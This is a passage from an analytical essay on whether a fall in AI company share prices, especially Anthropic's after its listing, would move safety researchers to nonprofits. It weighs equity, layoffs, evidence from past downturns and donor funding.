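| Early employee who has sold | $10 million outside the company | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 closer to leaving |
| Early employee who has not sold | $20 million in vested shares | $300,000 | $480,000 | $180,000 further from leaving |

The early employee who has sold her shares is the best prospect for a nonprofit. Four percent of her $10 million is $400,000 a year, which more than covers the $250,000 gap that remains after the fall. This assumes that her savings outside the company keep their value, and any money she moved into other technology shares would probably fall too. The new hire has moved just as far toward leaving but has no savings to draw on, and may have rent and student debt to pay.

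The result for the early employee who hasn't sold depends heavily on the four-cent assumption. At one cent per dollar, the break-even holding rises to $50 million and the fall brings him closer to leaving. The rule also works badly for the very rich. Fore, citing CNBC, reported that at least 400 early Anthropic hires would be worth $100 million or more. After a 60% fall, each would still have at least $40 million, enough to take almost any job regardless of salary. The wealth effect is probably strongest for people with a few million dollars, who may go from feeling financially secure to feeling that they need to keep earning.

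A researcher with $20 million who still works at a lab could have afforded to leave before the crash. Unless they were waiting for more shares to vest, they probably stayed because they like the work or think it does more good there, and a falling share price gives them little reason to reconsider.

An early employee whose grant has fully vested is different again. With no equity still to come, her pay gap in the example is only $50,000, and a crash cannot narrow it. It can only make her poorer. (Shares that an employee has pledged to charity, which Anthropic matches, are not savings in this sense.)

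The effect of a crash depends on whether it comes before or after employees sell their shares. In early December 2026, most Anthropic employees had been able to sell only about a tenth of theirs, so a crash that winter would destroy savings that might have paid for a move. By late 2027 many of them could have cash, and a crash then would narrow the pay gap with independent organizations without reducing that cash. That timing would be much more favorable to researchers moving. The advisers in 虎嗅网's article thought Anthropic staff wanted to turn shares into cash as soon as possible, despite their strong confidence in the company. This is sensible, since their jobs, pay and savings all depend on the same company.

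Employees who hold on to their company's shares risk a fall in their value. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after it listed, as Pau noted in November 2026 in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### How companies can restore the gap

If its shares lose value, a lab can try to keep its staff by granting them extra shares, or by replacing options that have become worthless with new ones at a lower exercise price, as Google did in 2009. It can also pay a cash bonus to people who promise to stay.

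In the example, the researcher's $500,000 a year in stock is about 6,000 shares at $83 each. If the share price fell 60%, the lab would have to give her about 15,000 shares a year to restore the original value. Issuing new shares requires no cash, which suits a company that is short of it, but it reduces every other shareholder's stake. Managers would have to choose whose grants to increase, and might favor the engineers who build the next model over safety researchers.

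When the share price falls, options with a low exercise price lose a smaller share of their value. EconoTimes reported that the average exercise price of Anthropic's options is $2.91. At a share price of $83, such an option is worth about $80 if exercised immediately, and after a 60% fall it is still worth about $30. An option with an exercise price of $60 would fall in value from $23 to nothing. Early employees presumably hold most of the options with low exercise prices, so later hires with higher exercise prices would have the stronger claim to a top-up.

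During the AI boom, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more to keep some researchers from joining Ilya Sutskever's company (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). If one lab's shares fell while its rivals were still hiring, it would have to make similar offers or lose people, mostly to those rivals. In an industry-wide slump, labs would have fewer outside offers to match, so they could let the value of employees' equity fall without making up the loss. The pay gap with nonprofits is therefore more likely to narrow, and stay narrow, if all the labs are in trouble.

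### What research on departures has found

Studies of other companies suggest that equity delays departures more than it prevents them. *The Option to Quit* (2018), by Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep, examines companies that granted options to a broad range of employees. After a large grant, fewer people left at first, but in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total, as one would expect if people were waiting for their options to vest. If safety researchers behave the same way, some will leave in 2027 and 2028 whatever the market does, and observers would wrongly attribute those departures to a slump in those years.

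In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared technology companies that listed on the stock market with others that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell in the weeks after they filed, which had little to do with their inventors. Bernstein used these market swings to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups. He found that skilled inventors were more likely to leave companies that listed. The quality of those companies' in-house patents, measured by later citations, fell by roughly 40% compared with companies that stayed private. The inventors who remained became less productive, but the listed companies also hired new people and bought technology from outside.

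This supports the idea that people leave once they can sell their shares, but there are other explanations. Managers of a listed company may prefer safer projects, which would drive away inventors who like risky ones. A listing may therefore raise *M* by making the old job less attractive as well as by making people richer. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who thought it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Safety researchers who agree may leave after the lock-up as much for that reason as for the money.

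Bernstein studied inventors, few of whom would have had a nonprofit to go to, and he tested the effect of a company going public, not of a later fall in its share price. His results are at best a rough guide to what safety researchers will do. But they raise the possibility that a high share price in 2027 would free more early employees to leave than a low one, which would count against the hope that a downturn will move researchers to independent organizations.

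There is little data on the labs themselves. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, as Nolan reported in 2025. OpenAI had the lowest rate despite making very large counteroffers. Money may matter less than those offers suggest, or OpenAI may have made them because so many people were leaving. The figures aren't limited to safety researchers and don't show how many people left for nonprofits.

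It is too early to know whether Anthropic's listing will lead to departures. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. Most shares are locked up until spring, so the first useful numbers are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

### After a layoff

For someone who has lost her job, the old salary and unvested shares are gone and no longer belong in the comparison. What counts is the best offer she can get elsewhere in industry. If that offer is worth *I* dollars a year, equity included, she takes independent work when

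*N* + *M* ≥ *I*.

Suppose again that the nonprofit pays $350,000. If a rival lab offers a laid-off researcher a package worth $450,000, she would have to value independent work at $100,000 a year or more to choose the nonprofit. Before the crash she would have had to value it at $550,000, and a colleague who kept her job would still have to value it at $250,000. If the laid-off researcher's best industry offer is $300,000, she may choose the nonprofit even if she would slightly prefer industry work at equal pay. So some researchers who would never have resigned to join a nonprofit may join one after a layoff.

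She may also decide to wait. Suppose she could start at the nonprofit now, or spend six months without pay for an even chance of a lab job worth $600,000 a year. Waiting would cost her $175,000 in pay. The lab job pays $250,000 a year more than the nonprofit, which at even odds is worth $125,000 a year, so she would need to expect to keep it for about 1.4 years to break even. Waiting is riskier still if the nonprofit might hire someone else in the meantime.

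Savings and severance pay let a laid-off researcher either take independent work at a lower salary or wait until the labs start hiring again, depending on which they prefer. A crash that wipes out people's savings may therefore push some researchers who would rather return to a lab into nonprofit jobs, because they can't afford to wait.

Contracts and visas also affect which offers a person can accept. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while still paying them. A nonprofit is unlikely to count as a rival, so it could hire these people sooner, though someone still being paid has little reason to hurry. DeepMind might also waive the clause for people it had laid off. Foreign workers in the United States often have much less time. Someone on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days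 after losing a job to find another sponsor or change status. METR says it can probably sponsor an H-1B outside the annual quota, which would be especially useful to researchers on student work permits.

*I* stays high if only one lab cuts its safety team. If several labs cut theirs at once, *I* falls for everyone, and the outcome depends on whether other technology companies, banks and start-ups are still hiring.

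## Where skilled people went in earlier downturns

A laid-off safety researcher who can't get a good offer from another lab might go to a nonprofit, but might also go to a bank or a large software company. In earlier downturns, skilled people seem to have looked for secure employers first. Public-interest organizations recruited well when they could offer that security.

### Schools that kept hiring

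The best evidence for the hopeful case comes from public schools in Florida. Nagler, Piopiunik and West (*Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, 2019) studied about 32,600 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers who had started their careers over a 40-year span that included eight recession years. They measured how much each teacher raised students' test scores, adjusting for the students' earlier scores and backgrounds. Teachers who had started in a recession were better at teaching math by 0.11 standard deviations of teacher effectiveness, and better at teaching reading by about half as much.

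The economists explain this with a simple model of how people choose jobs. Private employers reward ability more than schools do, so many able graduates take private jobs. In a recession those jobs become scarcer or pay less, and some of these graduates decide to teach instead. A laid-off researcher makes the same calculation when her best industry offer falls.

Most new teachers in a recession would have become teachers anyway, so a small average difference can reflect a large difference among the few who came because of the recession. Nagler and colleagues calculated that if only a tenth of these new teachers came because of the recession, that tenth must have been about one standard deviation better at teaching math than the people they displaced.

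Schools could take advantage of the recessions because they kept hiring. The number of teachers they need depends mostly on how many children enroll, and the number of new teachers each year did not clearly rise or fall with the economy. Teaching was also easy to enter. By the 2000s, a college graduate in Florida could start on a temporary certificate after passing one exam. AI safety nonprofits have much stricter requirements, and their budgets depend on donors, who may have less to give in a downturn.

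An employer that hires the same number of people in good times and bad gets better recruits in a recession. For example, a nonprofit that fills ten jobs a year might hire two researchers from labs instead of two of its usual recruits. If each does 50% more useful work than the person the nonprofit would otherwise have hired, it gains the equivalent of one extra employee, although two people have moved.

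Even that gain depends on the nonprofit's usual recruits being weaker than the people at the labs. That was a reasonable assumption for schools, where pay varies little with ability. It is much less certain for an organization like METR, which pays nearly as much as the labs and has hired a researcher who turned down offers from two of them.

The Florida result has other weaknesses. Teachers who started in the recessions of 1980 to 1982 were no better than average, and the effect comes mostly from later recessions. Schools may also have been pickier when they had more applicants, though Nagler and colleagues think this is unlikely, because credentials are a poor predictor of how well an inexperienced applicant will teach.

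Michael Boehm and Martin Watzinger found that economists who finished their PhDs in a recession were more productive in academia, probably because more of the able ones stayed there when private employers had less to offer. This is encouraging for university safety groups, which also compete with industry for people with technical doctorates. Conversely, the number of qualified applicants to Teach For America, a nonprofit that recruits high-achieving graduates to teach, fell sharply when the economy recovered after 2008.

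### Business graduates shut out of banking

When a weak stock market closes off the best-paid jobs, people may take the next best-paid ones. Oyer (2008), in *The Making of an Investment Banker*, compared the first jobs of Stanford business school alumni who graduated between 1960 and 1995 with stock market returns in the two years before they graduated. The job data came from a survey, which about 40% of those contacted answered. On average, 14% went into investment banking, which he defined broadly to include money management and venture capital. A market return 20 percentage points higher added about two points to that share.

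The swing around the 1987 crash was larger. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) reports that 26% of graduates became investment bankers two years before the crash and 17% did two years after it. If labs hired proportionally fewer new safety researchers, about a third of the people who would have joined a lab would have to do something else.

Oyer found some signs that business graduates kept out of banking went into consulting or started companies. He treated this cautiously because he had checked several industries, and a couple of them could show a link by chance. If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for nonprofits, because consultants were the best-paid group after bankers six to ten years after graduation, and founders came next. But Oyer did not test whether graduates went into nonprofit or government work, and people who pay for a business degree are probably less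 drawn to such work than safety researchers are.

His findings on later careers are more hopeful. People who went into banking because the market happened to be strong were much more likely to be working there years later. His estimates of that effect range from 28 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out zero, to 74. Similarly, a young researcher who joins a nonprofit because the labs aren't hiring might build her career there. The effect is probably weaker at nonprofits, though, because bankers had high pay as a reason to stay.

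In Florida, some of the best recruits left. Among teachers who started during the study period, those who started in a recession and later quit were better than those who started in normal times and later quit. Nonprofits could also lose some of their best recruits once labs start hiring again and can offer their former employees far more money.

### The search for a safe employer

The strongest evidence against the hopeful case comes from the start of the Covid pandemic. In *Flight to Safety*, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2020) used internal records from AngelList Talent, a recruitment website used mainly by start-ups. They followed 178,793 US users from February to May 2020 and compared each person's searches before and after the government declared a national emergency on March 13.

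After that date, people searched for employers that were 29% larger on average, but they accepted lower minimum salaries and considered more kinds of job and more locations. Applications per vacancy fell by 21% at companies with fewer than 50 employees, while there was no clear decline at larger companies. More experienced applicants accounted for the relative loss at small companies. Nothing similar happened in the same months of 2019, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

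Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024) reported in the published version of *Flight to Safety* that the number and quality of applications fell at less-established start-ups relative to more established ones, which affected whom the less-established ones hired. Too few newly unemployed people applied to small companies to make up for this.

The average company that received an application had 26 employees, about the size of a safety nonprofit. A researcher worried about her income might well see such a nonprofit as a risky employer, whatever she thinks of its mission. But a nonprofit that already holds three years of grant money is safer than a start-up that needs to raise money by the summer, and job seekers may recognize this if the nonprofit tells them how long its funding will last.

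The study covers only a few months of an unusual recession. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the effect could last longer in an ordinary recession, because consumer confidence fell less and recovered faster in 2020 than in the financial crisis.

Job security could explain the Florida result too. Teaching was useful to the public, but it was also relatively safe from layoffs. Nagler and colleagues could not separate the effect of better job prospects from that of relatively better pay. They also cite earlier studies in which more people sought government jobs during downturns. Those people may have wanted a steady job more than to serve the public.

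If so, safety researchers who leave AI companies may prefer government institutes and universities to small nonprofits. Some would choose a large technology company over all three. Public jobs aren't always secure, though. In the United States, teachers' job security fell considerably after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Who moved after the dot-com boom

The late-1990s internet boom resembles the AI boom more closely than an ordinary business cycle does. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records from 1994 to 2015 to follow skilled workers. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communications technology rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then fell to 19% after it. Workers already established in their careers accounted for almost none of the net movement into or out of the sector.

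This suggests that an AI downturn could mainly affect people who have not yet joined a lab. New PhDs would go elsewhere, while most researchers already in industry would stay there. However, the French records cover only private employers, so they cannot show how many technology workers moved to universities or government.

Workers who joined the technology sector during the boom started on about 5% more than similar people in other sectors, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over their first 15 years, they earned about €18,000 less in total. Only those in technical jobs had slower pay growth, mostly while they stayed in the same job, so layoffs were not the main cause.

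Hombert and Matray think the workers' skills went out of date unusually fast. They kept this explanation in a later version of the research, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), which ruled out the bust itself and differences in the workers' ability.

AI safety researchers' skills may also become outdated. Much of what someone knows about finding faults in one generation of models may be of little use two generations later. A laid-off researcher who waits a year for a lab job could become somewhat less valuable to employers, which is a reason to take a nonprofit job sooner if it lets her keep working with current models. But general skills, such as designing a good experiment, should last longer, and France's technology workers of the 1990s are only a loose comparison.

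### What happened to the ethics teams

The closest precedents are the AI ethics teams that technology companies closed in 2022 and 2023. Their members studied problems such as unfair algorithms, and many cared about their subject as much as safety researchers do about theirs.

Twitter dismissed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. VentureBeat reported that the whole team had been cut, and Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members saying they had lost their jobs. Safety researchers looking for nonprofit work that month would have faced the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to their field.

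The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, went into independent work. By February 2023 she was a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard, according to the university's notice of her article in The Atlantic, *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside* (2023). She also co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI systems. But she was already well known, which makes it easier to get a fellowship or persuade donors to back a new organization. Much less is publicly known about what the engineers on her team did next.

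Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others to different jobs at the company. It laid off the remaining members the following March, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Platformer did not report where the people who were laid off went.

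Lack of money was probably not the main reason. At a meeting after the October cut, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands very quickly. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

Meta also preferred to reassign people when it closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company expected to find other roles for most of the team's roughly two dozen members but gave no guarantees. Meta and Microsoft, like OpenAI later, had other jobs for most of the people whose teams they broke up, while Twitter dismissed its team during mass layoffs.

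Google's ethics researchers left in better times, and more of their destinations are known. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit that received $3.7 million from several foundations. Desmond reported in *Update on AI Ethics* that Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker joined Gebru there from Google. Margaret Mitchell, who had been Gebru's manager, became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a private AI company.

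Three of these four people went to a nonprofit, but it would be a mistake to expect the same share of a laid-off safety team to do so. Hanna had publicly criticized Google when she resigned, and Gebru had left in a conflict with its management, so they had strong reasons to avoid another large technology company. Hanna and Baker also had a nonprofit to join because Gebru had already found funders. Researchers laid off during a crash might have to raise money themselves, when donors are least able to give.

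### Larger layoffs and government recruiters

Meta's general layoffs affected more technical researchers than the closure of its ethics team did. In November 2022 it cut 11,000 jobs, 13% of its workforce, including a 50-person machine-learning research group called Probability. VentureBeat reported that 19 of its members worked on Bayesian modeling, a way of reasoning about uncertainty that is useful in testing AI systems. Another 17 worked on AI for designing chips and compilers and would have had obvious job options at other technology companies.

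In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while still hiring for its newest research team. The much larger cuts it announced in the spring of 2026 covered the whole company. No public tally shows where these people went, and there is no widely reported case of a researcher from either round moving into AI safety. Most had worked on improving models and products, so they would have had to change subject as well as employer.

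Some government agencies tried to recruit technology workers who were laid off in 2022. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had vacancies to fill and openly courted these workers. Agencies' hiring totals seldom record where recruits worked before, so it is hard to tell how many laid-off workers accepted, or how many stayed once companies began hiring again.

### How safety researchers may differ

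Most of the studies follow people starting a career, so they are a better guide to what new PhDs would do than to what the head of a lab's safety team would do. The Florida study is a small exception, because the recession effect was weakest among people who became teachers before 25 and larger among those who started later, some of whom had presumably given up other work. But even the later starters were new to teaching, while a senior safety researcher has spent years building skills and contacts that are worth most in her own field.

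Seniority could help or hinder a move to an independent organization. Well-known researchers such as Chowdhury and Gebru can start an organization or get a fellowship, while their less prominent colleagues have to find a vacancy. But senior people also have more offers from industry. In the AngelList study, the more experienced applicants turned away from small companies.

Safety researchers probably care more about their subject than the average worker does, which should make some of them more willing to join a nonprofit. How many would move depends on their second choice. Two researchers might both prefer to do safety work at a lab, but the first might choose safety work at a nonprofit next, while the second might choose ordinary engineering at a technology company, perhaps because it pays more or seems more secure. If the labs stopped hiring safety researchers, only the first would move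 to independent work.

Christopher Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of safety fellowship alumni work at labs outside the safety teams, which suggests that the first kind is more common. But those alumni chose their jobs when safety work was available at both labs and nonprofits. After widespread layoffs, many more of them might have to choose between leaving the field and waiting for a vacancy.

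## How far nonprofit funding depends on AI share prices

A laid-off researcher can move to a nonprofit only if it can pay her. Most AI safety nonprofits depend on donations, and several of their largest donors made fortunes in technology and still hold AI shares. Some of that money is already in nonprofits' bank accounts, where a crash wouldn't reduce it, but much more is still in shares or has only been promised.

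### Coefficient Giving and Epoch AI

Coefficient Giving has been the largest donor to AI safety for most of the field's history. It was called Open Philanthropy when Joe Carlsmith worked there. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reported that the organization has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes.

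In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally. This reduces their conflict of interest, but if Anthropic's shares lose half their value, the nonprofit will still have half as much to give from them. The size of the stake isn't public. In 2024 the couple's foundation also still seemed to own shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Meta has since invested heavily in AI.

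Coefficient Giving has been planning for more money. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity that funds global health programs, to $1 billion because it expected considerably more funding for such work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization might grow a lot, partly to spend faster. It made these plans before AI shares dropped in the fall.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists all donations of $70,000 or more. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with published amounts, or 96%. It gave $22.7 million in October 2026. The largest earlier grant on the list was $8.5 million, in April 2025, so the new one may have to last for more than a year.

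Epoch AI's smaller donors would not protect it much in a crash. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round, gave it $600,000. He also finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $646,000 in 2026. Another donor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, runs an investment fund that bets on AI. Schmidt Sciences, which paid for a pilot project, spends money that Eric Schmidt made at Google.

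Epoch AI also keeps some of its reserves in AI and chip stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A deep slump could therefore reduce its donations, savings and fees in the same year. The October grant would still give it time to adjust if it has received the cash and hasn't invested too much of it in AI.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

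Anthropic's listing created a far larger pool of possible donations. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. But the company's securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

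Employees' gifts are probably closer to reaching nonprofits. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program that matches the shares they donate. Under the plan documents, the company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share from newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, charity gets 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offer price. If the price then falls 60% before anyone sells them, they are worth about $133,000.

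Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same economic rights as its publicly traded shares but no vote, and they generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity that receives them is as exposed to the share price as any investor.

Paying the match in shares uses no cash, so a lab running short of money could continue it in a slump, just as it could give staff extra stock grants. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for these gifts.

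The third pool is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% increase in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50. At that price the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the new ones $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund, from $70 billion to $147 billion. No similar rule adds shares when the price falls.

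Probably little of this fund will go to independent safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its safety and interpretability research would stay inside the company, and it gave AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, recommended that the fund support effective existing nonprofits but found the plans too abstract to be excited about.

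The table gives the value of each pool at the offer price and after a 60% fall. The employee and match figures come from TechCrunch estimates made when the shares traded at about $95, and have been rescaled to a share price of $83.

| Pool | Value at $83 | After a 60% fall | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $45 billion | Not legally binding |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $20 billion | $8 billion | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
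| Company match | About $46 billion | $19 billion | Paid in shares |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $28 billion | Shares contributed, no timetable for spending |

Nonprofits can't plan a budget around values this unstable. In the last week of November, the combined value of the last three pools went from about $121 billion to about $175 billion as the share price swung.

### Promises, shares and cash

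If AI share prices fall 60%, the effect on a $10 million gift to a nonprofit depends on the form of the gift. If the donor has only pledged shares, the nonprofit would get at most $4 million, and the donor may feel too poor to give even that. If the donor has already handed over the shares but nobody has sold them, the nonprofit is certain to have $4 million. If the nonprofit has received cash, it still has the full $10 million.

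A *donor-advised fund* adds another step between donor and nonprofit. The donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, takes a tax deduction and later recommends grants. An employee can't take donated shares back after a crash, but the account has no annual payout requirement, so the money may sit there for years while nonprofits lay people off.

Little of Anthropic's own giving so far has been cash for safety research, and none of the following would pay a laid-off interpretability researcher to continue that work. The company has committed $200 million to work on AI and the labor market, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to Bay Area charities through 2027. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

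The pools are so large, though, that a crash would matter less than which causes the donors choose. Suppose about 1,400 people work in AI safety and each costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. The whole field then costs $420 million a year. If 5% of the employees' shares and the company match went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.3 billion at the offer price, enough for almost eight years. If the share price fell 60%, it would receive $1.3 billion, enough for about three years.

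The 5% is only an assumption, and global health and animal charities are already seeking donations from the same employees. But it suggests that a crash in 2028, after donors had sold shares and made grants, could leave safety nonprofits with more money than they had in 2025. A crash in early 2027 would make the nonprofits' existing donors poorer before the new ones had given much.

Other AI companies' wealth could help too. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. That matches OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in the fall of 2025, so the stake is probably worth more now. However, OpenAI has not listed its shares, and the foundation can't easily sell a large part of its stake to rescue nonprofits in a bad year.

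### How a fall in shares becomes a cut in grants

Suppose a donor has $8 billion in AI shares and $2 billion in other investments, and gives away 5% of the total each year, or $500 million. AI shares then halve, and the other investments fall 20% as the downturn spreads to the rest of the market. The donor now has $5.6 billion, and giving 5% of that comes to $280 million a year, 44% less than before.

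A nonprofit that got 96% of its donations from this donor would lose about 42% of them if the donor cut every grant by the same percentage. In practice donors cut unevenly, and they may protect organizations they have supported for years while turning away new applicants, which would make it harder for laid-off researchers to start a nonprofit.

The donor may still be richer than a few years earlier. If the AI shares had quadrupled before the crash, they were once worth $2 billion. With the other $2 billion, the donor then had $4 billion and gave $200 million a year. Giving after the crash is 40% higher than that. Whether nonprofits have to dismiss people depends on how much they grew during the boom. A nonprofit that kept its pre-boom budget can use the extra money to hire, but one that expanded until it needed its full share of the $500 million has to shrink.

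Donors can soften the fall by basing their giving on their average wealth over several years. Suppose this donor had $4 billion at the end of each of the two years before the peak, $10 billion at the end of the peak year, and $5.6 billion at the end of the crash year. With a three-year average, giving is $300 million in the peak year and about $327 million in the crash year. If wealth then stays at $5.6 billion, giving rises to $353 million the next year and falls to $280 million the year after. Nonprofits would have two years' warning, and laid-off researchers would arrive while grants were still rising. But giving would also grow more slowly during the boom, which donors who believe that AI is moving dangerously fast may not accept.

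A donor could also spend more than 5%. At $500 million a year, $5.6 billion would last about 11 years even if it earned nothing. A donor who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within a decade has little reason to save money for later. But after a crash, that donor might conclude that advanced AI is further away and that there is time to spend slowly.

### The case for holding AI shares anyway

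People in the field were discussing this danger well before Anthropic listed. A widely discussed argument from 2024 was based partly on the volatility of AI shares. The shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had fallen about 60% in 2022, and option prices implied roughly a 15% chance that they would lose more than half their value within a year. Investors also expected AI revenue to grow extremely fast. According to the argument, they might sell if revenue merely failed to double in some year, even while the technology kept improving.

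Donors' other investments would probably fall at the same time. Safety advocates might also look like alarmists taken in by a bubble. New rules would be harder to pass, and canceled projects and hostile press would damage morale. This could also discourage researchers from moving to independent organizations, because someone choosing between a nonprofit and a bank may not want to join a field that has just been publicly mocked.

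The same argument led to the prediction that funding would tighten less than it had in 2023, after FTX failed. That was a reasonable guess when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. Anthropic is now worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and the field's donors may soon depend on it far more, so the prediction can't be applied to the field now.

One reason people who worry about AI keep so much money in it is *mission hedging*, which means holding investments that do well when a donor's money is most needed. If AI advances quickly, the risks are greater, and AI shares will probably have risen. If it stalls, the shares will fall, but there will be less danger to spend money on reducing.

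In the following example, each investment of $1 billion has the same average result if fast progress and a stall are equally likely.

| $1 billion invested in | If AI advances fast | If AI stalls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Other assets | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Suppose a dollar does three times as much good when AI advances fast as when it stalls. If a billion dollars spent in a stall counts as one unit of good, the AI shares produce 6 units if AI advances fast and 0.4 if it stalls, an average of 3.2. The other assets produce 3.6 and 1.2, an average of 2.4. Holding AI shares as a hedge therefore does a third more good on average with the same average amount of money.

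But a hiring contraction is most likely if AI stalls, and then the donor who hedged has a third as much money as the one who didn't. Mission hedging prepares donors for a boom with too few safety researchers, but leaves them short of cash in a slump, when many researchers are looking for work. The hedge could also fail while AI kept advancing and becoming more dangerous, because excessive borrowing or high interest rates could still cause AI shares to crash.

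The strongest objection readers raised in 2024 was that owning AI shares would bias safety donors. One reader compared them to climate donors who own oil companies, and argued that safety donors would find reasons to sell later and would be slow to support a pause in AI development that would ruin their investments. Another suggested removing the personal gain by holding the shares in a foundation or donor-advised fund, much as Tuna and Moskovitz later did with their Anthropic stake. The first reader replied that the bias would remain, because people also want to be able to give away a billion dollars.

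The writer who made the original argument shared the worry about bias and credibility but doubted that selling would solve the funding problem, since other investments would probably fall in the same crash. He also thought selling could be enormously expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as the overall market. A donor with an ordinary index fund would miss at least 90% of what AI shares would have returned, and one who avoided AI altogether would miss 95%. The writer had about half his own stock market money in AI companies and was uneasy about the question.

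That calculation covers only what donors lose by selling if AI comes to dominate the economy. Donors also have to consider how likely that is and whether the money could still do much good by then. The critic thought the money might arrive only months before a catastrophe.

Another reader proposed the opposite investment, one that gains value when AI shares fall. A crash might delay dangerous AI, and a donor with cash could make good use of the extra years. The hopeful case depends on this kind of portfolio, because a donor who held one could hire a lab's whole interpretability team in the month it was laid off. The portfolio would lose money for as long as the boom lasted, which is probably why no large safety donor is known to hold one.

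A cheaper compromise would be for the donor in the earlier example to sell $1.5 billion of AI shares before the crash and keep the cash for three years of grants at $500 million a year. After the crash, the donor would have $6.35 billion, rather than $5.6 billion without the sale, and could pay every promised grant for three years. If AI shares doubled instead, the donor would miss a gain of $1.5 billion but still have $16.5 billion. That seems a small price for avoiding grant cuts during a crash, although a donor who is certain of fast AI progress would disagree.

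### What happened when FTX failed

Safety nonprofits have already lost a major donor suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the most prominent supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long funded AI safety. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to work on AI safety, preventing pandemics and related causes.

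In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that many of the grants they had promised would probably never be paid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because they expected the money.

Nonprofits also risked losing FTX money they had already received. Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, and the bankruptcy estate could try to recover FTX's gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist organizations, agreed to return about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, gave back a $1.25 million grant.

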